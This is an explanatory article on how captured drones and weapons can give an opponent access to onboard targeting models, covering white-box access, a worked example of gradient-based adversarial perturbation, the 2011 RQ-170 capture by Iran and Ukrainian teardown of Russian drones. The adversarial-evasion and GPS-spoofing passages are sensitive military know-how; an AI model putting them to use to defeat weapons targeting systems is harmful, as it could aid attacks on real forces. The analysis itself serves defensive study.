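# Captured drones and weapons as a source of white-box access to military AI

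## What white-box access means and what an AI-guided weapon carries

White-box access to a machine-learning model means having the numbers it learned in training, the arrangement of its layers, and the steps that prepare its input. Anyone who has these can run the model on any image and calculate how its output would change if a given pixel changed. Black-box access is weaker, because an outsider sees only the model's outputs. A company can limit outsiders to black-box access by running a model on its own servers, but an army that builds a model into a drone sends a copy towards the enemy with every flight. Some of those drones come down without exploding, so the enemy may be able to recover the model.

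What an enemy recovers from a captured weapon varies widely. A report that investigators "recovered the AI computer" may mean that they have a burnt circuit board, copied some maps, or can run the targeting model in a laboratory. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of what the model does in flight and what else the weapon stores.

### From camera frame to steering command

An onboard model is a trained neural network that a weapon stores and runs on its own computer. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, then adds up the products and passes the results on. Training sets the values of the weights. The architecture is the arrangement of the layers, without the weights. Two networks with the same architecture can do unrelated jobs if one was trained on pictures of tanks and the other on pictures of racing gates.

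Weapons carry their models on board largely because of jamming. CSIS, a Washington think tank, interviewed Ukrainian officers and manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which explains that electronic warfare cuts or degrades the link to the operator, so recognition has to run on the weapon itself. The study divides recognition into detecting an object, classifying it (as a vehicle, person or building) and tracking it from moment to moment.

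Arms makers seldom publish how their products do this, but universities do publish it for similar machines. *Project SCOUT* (Yousuf, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole chain for a Drexel University test drone that blocks incoming drones. The drone runs on a Jetson, one of Nvidia's small commercial AI computers. Investigators have also found Jetsons in several recovered Russian weapons.

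SCOUT's camera delivers images 720 pixels high to a queue that holds a single frame. A newer image overwrites an older one, so the drone never steers by an outdated image. The software scales the image and feeds it to an object detector, a network that marks the objects in a picture. SCOUT's detector belongs to YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used family of such networks. For each object, a detector of this kind outputs the corners of a box, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a class number, as in the drone system described in *Autonomous Navigation of Cloud-Controlled Quadcopters in Confined Spaces Using Multi-Modal Perception* (2025).

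A tracker then matches the new boxes with those from earlier frames. It keeps boxes with confidence as low as 0.06, because a blurred target may briefly score that low. A filter discards any box whose centre has moved more than twice the diagonal of the previous box, unless its confidence is higher than every score in the last ten frames.

What remains is the centre of one box, $(c_x, c_y)$, on a scale where the middle of the image is $(0.5, 0.5)$. The steering errors are

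$$e_u = c_x - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad e_v = c_y - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If the box sits at $(0.62, 0.45)$, the errors are 0.12 and −0.05, so the target is to the right and slightly above. The controller multiplies each error by a constant, adds a term for how fast the error is changing, caps the result and sends it to the flight controller as a velocity. Here the drone moves right and climbs a little. SCOUT moves only sideways and vertically. A weapon that dives on its target would add forward speed. The perception pipeline, from fetching the frame to publishing the filtered box, runs 48 times a second, or about 21 milliseconds per frame.

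Only the detector in this chain is learned. The rest is ordinary code, and some of its thresholds would be of great interest to an opponent. SCOUT, for example, clears its target after half a second without a valid detection. Someone who found a similar threshold in a captured weapon would know how long smoke has to hide a vehicle to make the weapon drop it, without having to analyze the neural network.

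### What sits in storage and what stays at base

The model takes up very little storage. The racing drone in *On Your Own* (2025) uses a YOLO detector with 3.2 million weights at two bytes each, or about 6.4 megabytes. Ukrainian military intelligence found a 128-gigabyte drive in the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that searches for a target and then dives on it), and suggested that the drive holds terrain images, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). A detector the size of the racing drone's would fill about 0.005 percent of that drive.

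An AI-guided weapon's storage can hold:

- The weights, usually in compiled form. Yousuf and colleagues first exported their trained network to a general exchange format called ONNX. Nvidia's TensorRT software then turned it into a binary file for one particular chip, merging layers and rounding the weights to 16 bits along the way. This raised the speed from 22.5 to 48 frames a second, and it also made the file harder for a stranger to interpret.
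- The code that prepares the images, tracks the target and steers.
- The target classes, a list that gives the detector's class numbers their names. The Ukrainian ZIR module, a camera and computer the size of a bar of soap, recognises infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air defence systems, armoured vehicles and tanks, according to CSIS.
- Terrain images, which let the weapon find its way without satellite navigation by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. They also show an opponent which areas the owner prepared to fly over.
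- Keys and credentials. The V2U carries a mobile-network router with a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider, and any weapon with a data link needs some means of identifying itself. A weapon with encrypted storage needs a decryption key as well, either from a chip on board or from the crew before launch.
- Logs of earlier flights, tests or faults, if the software writes them and nobody wipes them.

Much military AI is never carried on a drone or other weapon. Ukraine's Avengers team, part of the defence ministry's Delta battlefield-information system, trains models that analyse drone footage on the ministry's own computers. The team has built what it calls a universal military dataset, and a separate validation set with harder cases such as tanks under camouflage or netting. Manufacturers can train a model for their own drone on a filtered part of this data, inside the ministry's protected environment.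 CSIS describes the result as many small specialised models that run on cheap chips. An enemy who recovers one of those drones may get one small model, but not the dataset, the validation set or the larger analysis system.

The same kind of detector can run on a drone or remotely. For the cloud-controlled quadcopter mentioned above, a camera server passes the drone's video to a YOLO network with 2.6 million weights, slightly smaller than the racing drone's network. Someone who captured that quadcopter would get a camera and a radio, but not the network's weights.

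The separation is incomplete, though. Credentials on a captured weapon might give access to the systems behind it, at least until the owner revokes them. A model also retains traces of its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, lists several methods for inferring the contents of a model's training data from the model.

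### Four kinds of access

It helps to fix four terms for what an opponent can do after a loss.

| Access | What the opponent needs | What the opponent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The weapon in use, or footage of it | See which targets it attacks and which it misses |
| Bench testing | A captured unit that still works | Show it chosen inputs, as often as wanted and unseen by the owner |
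| Readable files | Storage that survived and that the opponent can decrypt or that was never encrypted | Copy code, target lists, maps and logs |
| White-box access | The weights, the architecture and the input processing | Run the model anywhere and compute its gradients |

Observation is the weakest of these forms of access, and white-box access is the strongest for examining the model. Bench testing and reading files fall between them in no fixed order, because either can be possible without the other. Bench testing needs a board that starts up, a camera or another way to feed in images, and some visible output. A technician can copy the drive from a dead board, provided the memory survived and isn't encrypted. Conversely, a drone that lands softly with well-encrypted storage may run for weeks on a bench while its files remain unreadable.

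Even readable files may not give white-box access. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* relays a New York Times investigation in which Ukrainian experts read terrain images and targeting code from unencrypted modules. Those files are useful, but the article does not mention weights. An opponent who finds the compiled model, a TensorRT file, can buy a matching Jetson (the cheapest cost $249) and test the model without the weapon. But the file only runs the network forwards, from image to boxes, and computes no gradients. For white-box access, the opponent still has to reconstruct the layers and weights, unless the developer left the ONNX version on the drive.

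The model's architecture is often easy to identify. Ukrainian engineers build heavily on open-source vision models, CSIS reports, so a file name or library in the weapon's storage may be enough to show which public design the model is based on.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attackers by knowledge in a similar way. Its general definition of a white-box attacker includes knowledge of the training data, and it places an attacker who knows "the model and its parameters but not the training data" in the intermediate gray-box category. By that definition, almost every captured weapon would yield gray-box access at best. But for evasion, meaning attacks that make a deployed model misread its input, the taxonomy counts full knowledge of the architecture and parameters as white-box. An opponent with a captured targeting model most plausibly wants to evade it, so the evasion definition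 is the useful one here.

Bench testing corresponds to what the taxonomy calls query access, in which the attacker submits inputs and receives outputs. How much each query reveals depends on the weapon. If a port or screen shows the confidence score, the attacker can see how it changes with each input. If the only sign is whether the seeker locks on, each test yields a yes or a no. Observing weapons in flight reveals less than either kind of test, because the attacker can put out decoys but has to wait for a weapon to fly past them.

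### Why knowing the weights makes the search direct

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model misreads it. The standard recipe comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Take an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, and a model with weights $\theta$. The loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse; training pushes it down. The attacker looks for a small change $\eta$ to the image that pushes it up, under the rule that no pixel value may move by more than a bound $\epsilon$. Their solution is

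$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient, $\nabla_x J$, contains one number per pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number, so every pixel value moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network and requires the weights.

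A classifier with two inputs and two weights is enough to show the effect. The inputs are the brightness of two pixels, from 0 to 1, and the score is $s = 4x_1 - 6x_2$. The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts the score to a probability of "tank", and the model labels the image a tank when that probability exceeds one half, which happens when $s$ is positive. The image $(0.6, 0.3)$ scores $2.4 - 1.8 = 0.6$, which gives a probability of 0.65. Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by 0.1.

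| Change | New pixels | Score | Probability of "tank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Both brighter | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Both darker | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| First brighter, second darker | (0.7, 0.2) | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| First darker, second brighter | (0.5, 0.4) | −0.4 | 0.40 |

Only the last change in the table hides the tank. An attacker who knows the weights can find it without the table. Darkening the first pixel lowers the score because its weight is positive, and brightening the second lowers it because its weight is negative. Together, these changes lower the score by $0.1 \times (4 + 6) = 1$, the largest drop possible within the bound. The formula is exact for a linear model like this one.

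The gap between the effects of a directed change and a random one grows with the number of pixels. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels holds about 1.2 million values. Suppose a linear model has one weight for each value, with a typical size of 0.01, and the attacker moves every value by one brightness step out of 255, which nobody would notice. If every move follows the sign of its weight, the score shifts by about 48. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the moves cancel and the typical shift is about 0.04. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise note that the expected effect of random noise on the score is zero.

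An attacker without the weights can still fool the model. In the toy example, an attacker with a working unit and a visible score could brighten one pixel at a time and learn both signs after three queries. For real networks, other methods estimate the gradient from the outputs, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. A patient team with a captured drone on a bench can run that many. The attacker can also train a substitute, called a surrogate model, and attack it with full access, hoping that the result also fools the real one. Specialists call this transfer. An attacker who has the weights doesn't need to query the unit or rely on transfer, and can repeat the calculation as often as a difficult problem requires.

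Repeating the step matters because real detectors aren't linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the one-step formula to explain why adversarial examples exist. Tests in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict that explanation, because the network was less linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The practical consequence is modest, since stronger attacks take a small step, recompute the gradient at the new point, bring the image back within the allowed bound and repeat, which is easy for an attacker who has the weights. The bound also takes a different form on a battlefield. An opponent can paint a vehicle or hang sheeting over it but can't edit the pixels inside a drone's camera, and whatever they paint has to work across distances, angles and light.

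### The order of questions after a loss

Someone judging what an opponent gained can save a lot of effort by asking questions in the right order, because an early answer often makes the later ones unnecessary.

1. Did the weapon carry a model at all, and for what job? A drone that its pilot steers by video may hold none, and a model that only matches terrain gives away nothing about how the weapon recognises tanks.
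2. What survived the landing? The drive and the computer board need separate answers.
3. Could the opponent read the storage? This turns on whether the owner encrypted it and where the key was.
4. Do the readable files include the weights, the architecture and the input processing, in a form that someone could use? Evidence that investigators read the code leaves this open.
5. If the files stayed closed, does the unit still run? Bench testing then becomes the likely route, and so do physical attacks on the chip to get the key or the model out.
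6. How many other weapons run the same model, and how soon can the owner replace it? Zvook, Ukraine's network of acoustic drone sensors, needs about a week to gather enough recordings of a new drone type, after which its developers update every station remotely, according to CSIS. A drone fleet on a similar schedule would limit the damage, though a retrained model may still fall for some of the attacks that an opponent built against its predecessor.

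## What Iran got from the RQ-170 it captured in 2011

In December 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance drone that Lockheed Martin had built and the CIA was flying out of Afghanistan. Over the following years Iran displayed the aircraft, broadcast video that it said came from the drone's storage, and built a family of lookalikes. Outsiders have had years to compare these claims with the results, so the case is a long record of what an opponent does with an intact machine and how badly outsiders can judge what the opponent has read from it. It doesn't show how hard it is to get a model's weights out of a wreck, because accounts of the loss describe cameras, encrypted computers and an autopilot on board, but no learned model. The design dates from about 2005, years before neural networks became the usual way to recognise objects in images.

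### An intact drone and a disputed cause

Iran announced on 4 December that it had shot down an RQ-170 near its eastern border, and four days later its state television showed an almost undamaged airframe, AIN (2011) reported. On the day of the announcement, NATO's ISAF Joint Command in Kabul suggested in *ISAF releases statement on missing Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2011) that the Iranians might mean an unarmed American aircraft whose operators had lost control of it over western Afghanistan "late last week". Martinez (2011) reported in *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran* that US officials soon told ABC News the drone had been on a CIA mission. They eventually confirmed that it had been watching Iran's military and nuclear sites.

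Sources disagree about the day Iran captured the drone. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran's cyber prowess* dates its disappearance to 29 November, while Wynne's *Can Iran Replicate U.S. Drones?* dates the capture to 2 December. The Aviationist (2026) gives 5 December for the crash, which can't be right, because Iran had announced the capture the day before. The wording of NATO's statement fits 2 December best, since that was a Friday and the statement came out on a Sunday.

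American officials considered bombing the wreck or sending a team to destroy or recover it. They dropped the idea because Iran could have called a raid an act of war, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran*. President Obama asked for the aircraft back, but Iran refused, so its engineers could study it for as long as they liked.

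How the drone came down is still disputed. Iran first said it had shot the drone down, but the airframe was almost undamaged, which made that hard to believe. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* gives a different account, based on an anonymous engineer who was working on the captured aircraft. A GPS receiver calculates its position from faint satellite signals, so a stronger transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). According to the engineer, Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which made it fall back on its autopilot. They then fed it false GPS data, so that it landed in Iran at coordinates its autopilot treated as its home base in Afghanistan. He said the drone damaged its belly on landing because the two sites differed in altitude by a few metres, and that Iran covered the underside with anti-American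 banners for this reason when it showed the aircraft on television.

US officials blamed a malfunction. The drone was programmed to fly back to base if it lost contact with its pilots, and it didn't come back. An industry executive told Dawn (2011) that this pointed to a "catastrophic" technical failure, and Loren Thompson, an analyst who also consulted for Lockheed, made the same argument. This is a good argument against plain jamming, but it does little to rule out spoofing, because the trick the engineer described uses the return programme to make the drone fly to a false home.

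Officials also pointed out that the control link was heavily encrypted and ran straight up to a satellite. Encryption stops outsiders from forging commands, which the engineer never claimed Iran had done, but it does not prevent jamming. The satellite link is a more serious obstacle, because an antenna that points at the sky is hard to jam from the ground. American engineers noted that the RQ-170 steers mainly by an inertial system, which tracks the aircraft's own movements without any outside signal, so false GPS data might not have carried the drone far off course.

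Iran also had to find the drone before it could interfere with it. In the Iran Times, Gormley, a specialist in unmanned aircraft, doubted that Iranian air defences could detect a stealth aircraft. John Bumgarner of the US Cyber Consequences Unit, a think tank, thought doing so would be close to science fiction. If Iran could locate the drone, though, jamming it would have been comparatively easy.

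The method the engineer described was already public, which lends his account some support. In 2003, Los Alamos National Laboratory described how an attacker first sends a false signal that matches the target's true position, then shifts it little by little. A conference paper given two months before the loss set out what a "seamless takeover" of civilian and military receivers would require. *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer* (Owano, 2011) reports that GPS specialists called the Iranian story technically possible but were not confident it was true. Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, doubted it.

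The closest thing to an official finding is a leaked account of a ten-week CIA investigation, which Fox News reported in February 2012 and The Christian Science Monitor later summarised. One of the drone's three main data streams had apparently begun sending bad information to its operators, and the fault may have led the drone to land itself. A congressional official told Fox flatly that Iran had not interfered, but the CIA reportedly couldn't establish the cause, so it's unclear what the denial was based on.

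A malfunction still seems more likely than spoofing. Spoofing would have required Iran to find a stealth drone, cut its satellite link and deceive its navigation, and nobody outside Iran has documented any of these steps. A fault that led the drone to land itself would also explain why the airframe was intact, unlike the officials' private theory that the drone ran out of fuel and crashed. The cause also affects what data Iran could have read. Observers believed the drone was programmed to erase its data in an emergency, and the fault that Fox described may have prevented the erasure.

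### What Iran read from the drone's storage

In April 2012 General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the aerospace force of the Revolutionary Guards, went on state television to prove that his experts had got into the drone's systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran says it has taken data from U.S. drone* (2012) quotes him claiming that they had recovered "part of the data that had been erased" and deciphered many codes. In the same appearance he also claimed that Iran had decoded everything and now had unlimited intelligence on the aircraft. The first claim is more believable, and if it is true, at least some of the drone's data had been erased.

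As proof, he said the drone had gone to California for technical work on 16 October 2010, had been in Kandahar on 18 November, and had gone to Los Angeles in December, where technicians tested its sensors. He also said it had flown over Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan two weeks before the raid that killed bin Laden.

Iran's claim that the drone had flown over Osama bin Laden's compound proves little. Dawn had reported in December 2011 that American intelligence used the RQ-170 to watch the compound, so Iran could have learned from the press that the type had flown there, though not that this particular aircraft had. Los Angeles is also easy to guess, because Lockheed's Skunk Works, which built the drone, is nearby in Palmdale. The exact dates are harder to guess, but only the Americans could check them, and the Defense Department declined to comment. Tyler Rogoway, an aviation writer,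 thought a commander who gave such specifics was telling Washington that he really had the data. Senator Joe Lieberman considered the claims more Iranian bluster.

The video that Iran broadcast in February 2013 was better evidence than the details it had given earlier. In *Iran releases decoded footage from captured U.S stealthy RQ-170 drone*, Cenciotti (2013) recognised the area around Kandahar airfield as the drone came in to land, and identified a C-130 transport plane and at least one Reaper drone among the shelters. He had dismissed the earlier details as things that anyone could piece together from open sources and some spying. The footage convinced him that Iran had got into at least some of the drone's storage, and that the automatic erasure had not cleared all of it.

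Nobody could independently verify that the pictures came from this aircraft, and the Pentagon would not confirm it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Trumpeting technological strength, Iran releases video*. Fifteen years after the loss, NDTV's *The Beast Of Kandahar* still called the question open. A news report preserved by News Sniffer, which records changes to online articles, said Iran might have decrypted classified video or might simply have played back unencrypted camera recordings. Unencrypted video would not have been unusual. In 2009 American forces in Iraq found days' worth of US drone video on militants' laptops. The militants had intercepted it with cheap software because the drones transmitted it unencrypted.

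Iran probably read some video from the drone and may well have read maintenance records, but it has given outsiders no reason to believe that it broke strong encryption or read the flight software. Hajizadeh said that his experts were "fully dominant" over the drone's programs, but he showed nothing that required access to them.

### From mock-up to flying copies

After years of copying work, the Revolutionary Guards displayed a full-size lookalike beside the original on 11 May 2014, with Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei in attendance. The type later became known as the Shahed-171 Simorgh. Iran Times (2014) acknowledged that the outside was convincing, but nobody could inspect the electronics, and the Guards did not mention the rubbery coating that absorbs radar. Industry sources in USNI News' *Iranian Copy of U.S. Unmanned Stealth Aircraft is a Fake* called the copies cheap mock-ups.

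In 2014, Iran claimed the first flight of its copy. Carey (2014) reported in *Iran Claims First Flight of Reverse Engineered RQ-170 Drone* that Hajizadeh planned to have at least four copies in service by March 2015. The Iranian version would carry bombs, which the American one did not, and Iran described the design as a mixture of American and Iranian.

An aerospace engineer who knew the RQ-170 watched video of Iran's copy in flight for The National Interest's *Did Iran Just Create a Stealth Drone from Captured American Tech?* and concluded that it was a model, perhaps a fifth of full size. It rocked from side to side at a rate that suggested a small aircraft, and a light civilian helicopter kept pace with it at 80 to 90 knots, which is slow for a jet. The Pentagon's spokesman told reporters that the copy could not match American technology, according to RFE/RL's *Pentagon Says Iranian Drone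 Does Not Match U.S. Technology*.

The next version, the Saegheh (some sources write Saeqeh), was openly a different aircraft. The Guards unveiled it on 1 October 2016 as a scale model with four guided bombs underneath, according to The Washington Institute. A later television report from a factory, which StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2016) considered propaganda, showed thirteen airframes. Two appeared to be jet prototypes, and the other eleven had the RQ-170's outline with a propeller at the back.

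Doubts about whether any of these could fly a mission ended on 10 February 2018, when an Israeli Apache helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had taken off near Palmyra in Syria and crossed northern Jordan into Israeli airspace. Brigadier General Tomer Bar, chief of staff of the Israeli Air Force, said that the Iranians had "more or less duplicated" the Sentinel (Defense News, 2018).

It is less clear which copy Israel shot down. Bar called it a Shahed-171, which should have a jet engine, but Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone specialist, saw no trail of hot exhaust in the video. Experts who spoke to the Washington Post, in a report The Day ran as *The drone shot down by Israel was an Iranian copy*, thought it looked like a Saegheh. The Israeli military gave its wingspan as about 85 feet (26 metres), against about 20 metres for the RQ-170. An Iranian defence analyst's 2020 chart, which The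 Aviationist reproduced, shows the Shahed-171 as a full-size copy, the jet version of the Saegheh at 60 percent, a smaller type at 40 percent, and propeller versions of the two reduced sizes. No copy on the chart is bigger than the RQ-170, so the military may have got the wingspan wrong.

Iran exercised with more flying-wing drones, in jet and propeller versions, on the island of Qeshm in 2019. On 15 March 2021 Israeli F-35s shot down two flying wings that Israel called Shahed-197s. Lappin and Binnie report in *IDF details Iranian UAV incursions* that the wreckage contained handguns, presumably for militants in the Palestinian territories. An Iranian video from November 2023 shows workers lifting airframes out of moulds and fitting electronics to them, which looks like production.

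On 2 April 2026, during the US campaign against Iran, US Central Command published video of a strike on a parked flying-wing drone. UNN's *US destroyed Iranian Shahed-171, created after capture of secret RQ-170 drone* (2026) identified it as a Shahed-171, following the trade publication Defense Express. The Aviationist was more cautious, quoting an observer who couldn't tell whether the drone was a Shahed-171 or a Shahed-191. The way a missile launcher exploded in the same video also suggested that the targets might have been decoys. Iran certainly has such aircraft, but the video is weak evidence that the US destroyed a full-size copy of the RQ-170.

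Bar's phrase "more or less duplicated" describes the outside of the aircraft. The parts that made the RQ-170 valuable look different in the record.

| Part of the RQ-170 | What the Iranian aircraft show |
|---|---|
| Flying-wing shape, grilled air intake, two humps on the wings | Reproduced, and visible in photographs and video |
| Engine | Some versions have a jet and others a propeller; no evidence that Iran copied the original engine |
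| Radar-absorbing coating | No public evidence |
| Cameras, radar and other sensors | No evidence that any match the original |
| Autopilot, data link and mission software | The aircraft fly and navigate, but nothing ties their software to American code |

The drone's shape provides only part of its stealth. The War Zone's *Iran Unveils Fleet of Combat Drones, Claims They're Copies of Captured RQ-170* noted that a propeller on the tail makes an aircraft easier to detect by radar, and listed other things the original needed, including precisely made composite structures and a sensor suite that fits in a small airframe. Michael Elleman, a missile expert at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, told Wynne that copying the drone would be like working out a recipe from a piece of cake. Iranian chemists might identify the coating's ingredients, but they would not learn how Lockheed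 had processed them, and the processing gives the material its structure and much of its effect.

### How the early verdicts held up

Many American assessments in the first months were dismissive. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta was among the more cautious. In December 2011 he declined to discuss the aircraft in detail and said he was unsure what state the parts were in or what Iran could derive from them (Miles 2011, *Panetta defends intelligence operations*). By April he seriously questioned whether Iran could do what it said. John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org, a defence information site, was the most dismissive, telling Wynne that the loss would have no effect on American surveillance of Iran or American interests generally. He thought Iran could reproduce the airframe in months but would need more or less forever to reproduce the rest.

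Pike was right about the rest. If anything, he overestimated Iran on the airframe, since it took 29 months to show a lookalike and more than six years to fly one over Israel. His claim of "no effect" has held up less well. He reasoned that the Sentinel met an American need for long surveillance that Iran didn't share. But Iran wanted a drone that could carry bombs, test air defences and smuggle pistols, and a propeller aircraft with the Sentinel's outline could do that. The 2018 flight over Israel set off an Israeli raid on the drone's command vehicle in Syria, during which Syrian air defences shot down an Israeli F-16.

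The Sentinel's importance to Iran is easy to overstate. Iran had been building drones since the 1980s and copying foreign ones, so it would probably have had drones to send over Israel anyway. Both known flights towards Israel ended with the drones shot down. NDTV links the Sentinel to the Shahed-136, the cheap attack drone that Russia has used in Ukraine, but offers no engineering evidence.

Brookings' *What Does the Downed U.S. Drone in Iran Mean for U.S. Security?* judged in December 2011 that Iran lacked the skill and industry to reverse-engineer the aircraft "in a major way", but that having even a damaged system makes it far easier to defend against the type or build a derivative. Iran did build a derivative, but whether it improved its defences is unknown. Elleman expected it to measure the captured airframe's radar reflections and adjust its air defences accordingly. He also expected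 it to study the sensors to learn what the Americans were looking for, so that it could hide its sites better. Either gain would be most useful if kept secret, so Iran's public displays are a poor guide to what it learned. They probably exaggerate what impresses a television audience and omit what Iran had reason to conceal.

The other hidden gain was the chance to trade the captured technology. Brookings recalled that Serbs sold parts of an American F-117 stealth fighter that crashed during the Balkan wars of the 1990s, and that pieces of the stealth helicopter lost in the bin Laden raid reputedly went from Pakistan to China. Iran had shown several captured American drones to Russian experts in July 2011, and its engineer said his colleagues had learned how to take the Sentinel from such earlier captures. In 2012 Iranian officials named Russia and China as the countries most eager for details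 of the Sentinel. Pike assumed that both saw it once the price was right. No one has documented a deal, but the owner of a lost weapon should expect that its opponent's friends may study it too.

Copying works much better when the original is simple. The United States has since copied the Shahed-136 as a drone called LUCAS, which costs an estimated $35,000. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, described the method as capturing a Shahed, pulling its guts out and sending it to America.

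### Which kinds of access Iran had

Iran already had observation, one of the four kinds of access set out earlier, before the capture if its engineer is right that Iran had been watching American drones since 2007. Once it had the drone, Iran could do a form of bench testing by aiming a radar at the grounded airframe instead of feeding images to a camera. But nobody has shown that Iran ever got the drone's own computers to run.

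The video and perhaps the maintenance dates count as readable files. There is no sign that Iran got anything like white-box access, even in the loose sense of having usable flight software. Hajizadeh did claim "access to software and hardware", but that could mean anything from a maintenance log to the complete source code.

Capturing the RQ-170 didn't reveal how to make its coating, because the manufacturing process can't be worked out from the finished material. A model on board a captured weapon doesn't have that protection. A copy of its weights works even if the opponent could never have trained the model, so a weak industrial base is no obstacle. The remaining safeguards are encryption and erasure. American officials relied on both in 2011, and some of the drone's video probably got out anyway.

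## How Ukraine takes apart recovered drones and what that shows

Ukraine has a steady supply of wreckage, whereas Iran had one nearly intact aircraft and years to study it. Ukraine's military intelligence agency publishes part of what its specialists find. DroneXL (2026) reported that by March 2026 the agency had catalogued 5,534 foreign components from 190 Russian weapon units. A few of those weapons contained an Nvidia Jetson computer, and Ukrainian teams had to judge from the hardware whether the weapons used AI.

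### From wreck to working description

In autumn 2026 an institution under Ukraine's Defence Ministry let journalists see how it studies Russian weapons. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026) names neither the institution nor its staff, because the newspaper had to promise them anonymity. The researchers look for weak points in the weapons, help develop countermeasures and try to anticipate what Russian engineers will do next.

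Ukrainian specialists first identify a drone and document its basic features, then dismantle it and map its internal systems. The wiring is the most useful part of that map for studying AI. If the camera's cable runs to a computer, software on board processes the picture. If it runs to a radio modem, a person is probably watching the video, and the drone may not need an AI model.

Next the researchers trace the components to their manufacturers. Ukrainian military intelligence lists foreign parts on a public portal, War & Sanctions. War & Sanctions' *Unidentified UAV* (2025) describes a voltage-converter chip from a drone whose name the agency didn't know. The chip is marked 2449, a date code for the 49th week of 2024. So Russia assembled the drone no earlier than December 2024 and lost it before 20 August 2025, when the agency published the entry.

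Somebody on the Russian side often tries to prevent this. The researchers showed the Kyiv Independent antenna chips with the markings scratched off, which they think was done to hide how American and European electronics get past sanctions. One of them said a chip without markings can still be identified, but this takes special equipment and scarce time instead of a glance. Labels can also be wrong. In September 2025 the munitions photo archive OSMP (2025) recorded a modem from a Gerbera, a cheap Russian drone that often serves as a decoy. The modem was labeled as an ordinary industrial model for fixed sites, but Ukrainian military sources said it was a far more capable module that lets drones relay signals for one another.

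Working out what each part contributed to the flight can take months or years. The institution lacks equipment, money and expertise. Even with help from foreign partners, some chips remain nearly impossible to decipher without internal documents that their manufacturers are often unwilling to share. During the visit, the team had a newly recovered magnetometer, a sensor that measures the Earth's magnetic field. They suspected that it keeps a drone on course when jamming blocks satellite navigation, but they had owned it for just a week or two and would not say for certain.

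Analysts can skip most of that work with a Jetson, since anyone can buy one and look up what it does. But Nvidia's *Jetson FAQ* explains that each module ships without any software, and that the customer attaches it to a carrier board (the larger board with the sockets for camera, drive and power) and installs a software image. Identifying the module therefore shows what the weapon could compute, but not what it did compute, which depends on files that the customer installed and Nvidia never saw.

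The researchers also judge whether a new feature is an experiment or the start of series production. Because a countermeasure usually takes four to six months, they have to guess early which changes are worth countering. The best clues are in the workmanship, such as whether a part was added to a finished drone or the drone was built to carry it. One of the first drones to carry a camera, from late 2022, had a Canon still in its retail casing, with glue holding the settings in place against vibration. A few months later they recovered a Sony that had been stripped down to its lens and wiring. Some drones also have "E" or "EE" on the tail fins, which the researchers believe stands for "experiment".

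### What War&Sanctions publishes

Ukraine's National Agency on Corruption Prevention ran the component database before military intelligence did. The list held more than 2,600 parts from Russian and Iranian weapons when the agency announced an update in *New components from "Shaheds", "Kalibr" and "Iskanders"*. Military intelligence launched its own version of the portal on 1 June 2024, and foreign electronics was one of the three sections open that day, according to *Portal "War and Sanctions" is updated*, a client notice from the law firm Avellum. By September 2025 the list had more than 5,000 components from 177 weapons, RBC-Ukraine reported.

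War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025) is a short entry on the AI computer from an upgraded Shahed, the one-way attack drone that Iran designed and Russia builds as the Geran. It gives a photograph, the part's name, its maker, the country where the maker has its headquarters and the publication date, along with a request for information about the part's origin, use or supply chain. The country field can mislead readers, because a company with an American head office may manufacture elsewhere and sell through dealers it doesn't know. The entry doesn't describe the module's contents.

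That omission makes sense because the agency publishes the lists to help Ukraine and its partners cut off Russia's supplies. Naming foreign parts serves that purpose, and ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) ends with a call for tighter sanctions. Specialists have good reason to keep secret what they read from a drone's storage, because publishing it would mainly warn Russia what to change. Ukrainian experts did read code from Russian Molniya drones in 2026, so the lack of software findings on the portal is weak evidence that nobody has any.

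Outsiders have little chance to check the lists. When the agency described a Russian decoy drone made entirely of Chinese parts, The War Zone reported the findings but said it couldn't independently verify them. Still, photographs of labelled parts are harder to get wrong than a general's claims on television, and a manufacturer who doubts an entry can check the markings.

### The V2U

The agency published its findings on the V2U loitering munition on 9 June 2025, when the weapon was already known. Long War Journal traces it to an event for tank crews in Kazan in September 2024 and dates its first known combat use, in Ukraine's Sumy region, to February 2025.

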